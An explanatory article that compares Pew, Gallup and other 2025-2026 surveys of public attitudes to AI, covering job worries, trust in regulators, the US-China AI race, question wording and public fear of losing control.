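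The evidence of a change is clearer among young Americans, because Pew had asked them about jobs before. In an analysis published in August, another Pew team found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. They were now as likely to expect this as people aged 30 to 64. Americans aged 65 and over were slightly less likely to expect it, but most still did.

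### Who should regulate AI, and who is ahead

The 2026 study also measured trust in foreign regulators, and this time China did better than the United States and the EU. According to The News International, a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

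*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives the number of places as 12 instead of seven. Both numbers could be right if Pew asked the question in 12 places and the medians cover only the middle-income ones. Pew's June report on the United States also included 12 countries that Pew had not polled a year earlier, so Pew may have asked the question only where it had no recent figures.

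On either count, the result covers a minority of the 37 countries, so it does not show that the world now trusts China most to regulate AI. Those countries are also very different from the mostly high-income countries in the 2025 survey, so the two surveys do not show that trust in China rose from 27% to 43%, or that trust in the EU fell from 53% to 34%. China was already ahead of the United States on this question in Indonesia and South Africa in 2025. Trust in China may still have grown since then, and Fagan linked the new results to its improving image in many middle-income countries, which Schulman and colleagues had documented in July.

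Pew has also asked Americans which country is more advanced in developing AI. In a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure, according to *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

Men were more likely than women to say the United States was ahead (18% to 7%), as were Republicans compared with Democrats (17% to 9%). In all four groups, though, more people named China. Among both users and non-users of AI chatbots, 36% named China. Users were less likely to be unsure and more likely to say the United States was ahead (16% to 9%).

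Among Americans, 43% thought it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it was not too important or not at all important. Older people were more likely to call it extremely or very important (56% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 26% of adults under 30), as were Republicans (54%, compared with 34% of Democrats).

The same survey included a question about inequality between countries, whereas the 37-country study covered inequality between rich and poor people. About half of Americans (51%) thought AI would increase the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% thought it would reduce it, and a quarter were not sure. People with a bachelor's degree were more likely than those without one to expect a wider gap (62% to 46%).

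## What the AI surveys can and cannot show

On 17 September 2026, Pew reported that more people were worried than enthusiastic about AI in nearly all of the 37 countries it had polled. Six days later, the polling company Gallup published a survey of 37 countries, some of them different from Pew's. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, concluded that optimism outweighed concern. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries.

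| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | February to June 2026 | 2026 World Poll, still under way |
| Backing | Mainly The Pew Charitable Trusts | Partnership with Microsoft |
| Question | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | Whether people feel happy, sad, worried and so on about AI |
| Answers | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | Yes or no to each feeling |
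| Who answers | Everyone | Only people who have heard of AI |

### Why Pew and Gallup seem to disagree

Both results can be right, because Gallup lets people report several feelings while Pew asks them to weigh one against another. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 have only positive feelings about AI, 15 have only negative ones and 65 have both (the numbers are invented). Gallup would find more people with positive feelings (85) than with negative ones (80). If 22 of the 65 lean towards concern and the rest are evenly balanced, Pew would find 37 people more concerned than excited, 20 more excited than concerned and 43 equally both.

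Gallup settled on its format after trying a question closer to Pew's. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. One draft question asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and several participants objected to the choice. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Pew's question is better than that draft because it has a middle answer, but she would presumably still have counted as more excited than concerned, and the results would not have shown her worry.

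"Excited" is also a strong word. In YouGov's *AI’s rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 16% of people felt optimistic about AI's growing role over the next decade, but only 7% felt excited. Someone who finds AI useful but isn't excited about it has no obvious answer to choose on Pew's scale.

The choice of countries explains much less of the gap. On Pew's question, concern leads excitement almost everywhere. In 2025 it led in all nine middle-income countries and in 14 of the 16 high-income ones. In 2026 АПН listed five places where excitement led, while TechSpot counted only Israel, perhaps because it ignored very small leads. Even with five, a different selection of countries seems unlikely to produce a result like Gallup's.

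Canada is a good test because Pew and Gallup both polled it. Pew found that half of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI in 2026, and only 9% had been mainly excited the year before. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Diego-Rosell named Canada, the UK and the Netherlands among the most worried countries in Gallup's data too. Yet negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, so Canadians can be among the most worried people in Gallup's survey and still report more positive feelings than negative ones.

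The two polls also differ in whom they ask. Gallup puts its attitude questions only to people who have heard of AI, a median of 81%. Pew asks everyone, and in 2025 around four in ten Kenyan adults said how AI made them feel even though they had apparently not heard of it before the survey. Pew had just told them that AI learns human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Gallup mentions uses such as writing text and names particular tools, because it found that abstract definitions confused people. Some respondents may therefore have had different technologies in mind in the two surveys. This could matter a good deal in Kenya but not much in Canada, where 8% had heard nothing about AI.

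Having heard of AI is not the same as having used it. On average, 57% of the people Gallup polled had never done so, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). (Gault gives 43% as the share who use AI daily, but this is more likely the share who have ever used it.)

Microsoft sells AI products and benefits from good news about them, which is a reason to read the questions closely, but the format can explain the difference without any bias by Gallup. Poor interviewing by one side is also an unlikely explanation, because Gallup was one of three organisations that directed the fieldwork for Pew's spring 2026 survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026).

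### An experiment on wording

An experiment is a better test of whether wording matters than a comparison of two different polls. Jordan Lippert, Laura Clancy and Laura Silver of Pew ran one on a question they were considering for the Global Attitudes Survey, about which countries are global superpowers. Silver (2026), in *What We Learned From a Survey Experiment About Global ‘Superpowers’*, explains that Pew's older questions made people choose the leading economic or military power from a fixed list. People who thought there were several superpowers, or none, could not say so.

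The team first interviewed 12 American adults in winter 2024 about a draft question asking whether the world was unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. Some did not understand those words, and a couple thought that "superpower" meant a supernatural ability. The revised question defined a superpower as a country that is both militarily and economically dominant, and asked people to name any that qualified.

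In March 2026, Pew tried two forms of this question on its American panel. In one, people could name up to six countries as superpowers, or answer "none" or "don't know". In the other, Pew first asked whether there were any superpowers, and only people who said yes were asked to name them. The United States came first in both versions, followed by China and Russia, and similar shares of people named one superpower or two. But more people were unsure in the version with the preliminary question, where 23% were not sure whether there were any superpowers and another 5% were not sure which countries they were.

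Wording changed the percentages more than it changed the ranking. If the same is true of AI, a small difference between two polls means little when one of them makes it easier to say "not sure". Pew's jobs question offers that answer, and a median of 25% chose it in 2026. Its concern-excitement question does not, and only 1% of Americans gave no answer to it in 2025. The experiment took place only in the United States, though, and people elsewhere may react differently, especially when speaking to an interviewer.

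Wording also sometimes seems to change how countries rank. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed another international survey, in which people in 29 countries said how worried they were that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. Worry was highest in the Philippines, at about 82%. But on Pew's jobs question, according to TechSpot, it was one of two countries where "not sure" was the most common answer. Many Filipinos may fear job losses but not feel able to predict whether they will happen.

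Brazil is another example. It had one of the highest levels of concern in both of Pew's AI surveys. But the news outlet GZERO Media (2026) reported that Brazil was among the most positive countries in a June 2026 poll by the research company Public First, which asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The polls' samples may also differ, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from wording.

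Bautista and colleagues criticise general questions about AI because people judge its uses separately. A person may welcome software that helps a surgeon but refuse to ride in a driverless car. Bautista and colleagues do not name Pew, but their objection applies to its concern-excitement question. Pew's questions about jobs and inequality only partly address this objection because they concern AI's effects on society rather than particular uses.

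The UnPopulist's caveat about interview methods applies to the AI results too, because people may sound more cheerful when talking to a stranger than when filling in a form. Pew Research Center tells readers that it has changed its interview methods in several countries and that it may then show trends from another method. Those notes help readers spot doubtful comparisons but don't correct them. Pew could estimate how much the method affects the answers by asking the AI questions by two interview methods in the same country, as it did with favourability in Poland and Hungary.

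### Is concern growing?

The rise in median concern from 34% in 2025 to 37% in 2026 is hard to interpret because a change in the mix of countries can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. In 2025, the median was 36% for high-income countries and 31% for middle-income ones. A larger share of the countries Pew polled in 2026 were middle-income, so the three-point rise may understate the real change.

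Concern rose by five points in Canada, but opinion did not shift the same way in every country. In Nigeria, the share who were mainly excited grew from 20% to 25%, according to АПН's figures for 2026. In Israel it stayed at 29%, and in South Korea it fell only from 22% to 21%. АПН picked out these countries because opinion there was unusual, so they don't represent the rest. The best single measure would be the median change across all the countries that Pew polled in both years.

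A longer series is more useful still. These are Pew's results for the United States, which The Living Library reprinted:

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the growth in concern from 2021 to 2026 came between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT were becoming widely known. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed to the increase, but Pew did not ask people why they had become more concerned.

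### Income, awareness and worry

People in richer, better-informed countries expect more job losses from AI, but this doesn't show that learning about AI makes people pessimistic, because those countries also have older populations and different news media. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* found the same link between income and concern in Pew's 2025 data, but noted that South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria, the least sceptical countries, had little in common.

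Some of the gap in expectations about jobs comes from people who have no firm view. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, people with more money and education are more likely to expect job losses, largely because others are less certain. Across all 37 countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% expected little difference and 9% expected more jobs. Among people who chose one of those three answers, roughly 68% expected fewer jobs. In the United States, Pew Research Center's figures were 71%, 10% and 5%, which gives 83%. Leaving out the undecided shrinks the gap between Americans and the median from 25 points to about 15. This comparison is approximate because the three medians can come from different countries, but it suggests that awareness may turn some undecided people into pessimists without changing the minds of many optimists.

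A pattern among countries can also be the opposite of the pattern among individuals. Gallup found that frequent users of AI tend to trust it more and worry less. Yet people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell told Gault that the cause is unclear even among individuals, since using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust it may use it more.

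Bautista and colleagues measured how much a person's country has to do with their attitude. They used the intraclass correlation, which is

ICC = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries).

The share of variation in opinion that lies between countries would be 0 if opinion were divided in the same way in every country, and 1 if people in each country all agreed with one another but countries differed. For attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery, it was only about 0.05 to 0.07. National averages can still differ widely, as they did for worry about jobs (43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines). But more than 93% of the variation was among people in the same country, so differences in national income or awareness can explain only a small part of who worries.

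To find out whether awareness causes worry, pollsters could interview the same people before and after they learn more about AI. They could also give a random half of a sample information about AI before asking for their views. Pew could do either with its American panel, but not with surveys that interview new people abroad each year.

### Fear of losing control

Some of the most serious warnings about AI concern advanced systems that people can no longer control. Pew has published no questions from its 2025 and 2026 international surveys about loss of human control, a catastrophe, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Pew holds back some questions for later reports, so it may still publish results on these subjects.

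Asking about general concern is a poor substitute for such questions. People may say they are more concerned than excited because they fear that AI will escape human control, or because they dislike automated customer service. Others may enjoy using AI every day and still think it could end in disaster. In Gallup's trial interviews, one South African called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee and took pride in it, but also feared that AI would kill people because it knows their weaknesses.

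Diego-Rosell suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may bring that mood to questions about technology, so some of the unease may not be about AI. This might help explain the results in Egypt and Palestine.

GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns in Public First's survey, along with lost jobs and misuse. Many people described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Pew's figure of 37% can't show how many people share that fear, or whether they think loss of control is likely.

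Pew could ask people directly how likely they think humans are to lose control of advanced AI within 20 years, and how bad that would be. The questions would need plain words and a "not sure" option. They would also need to describe the kind of AI system involved, because Gallup's participants usually took "AI" to mean chatbots.
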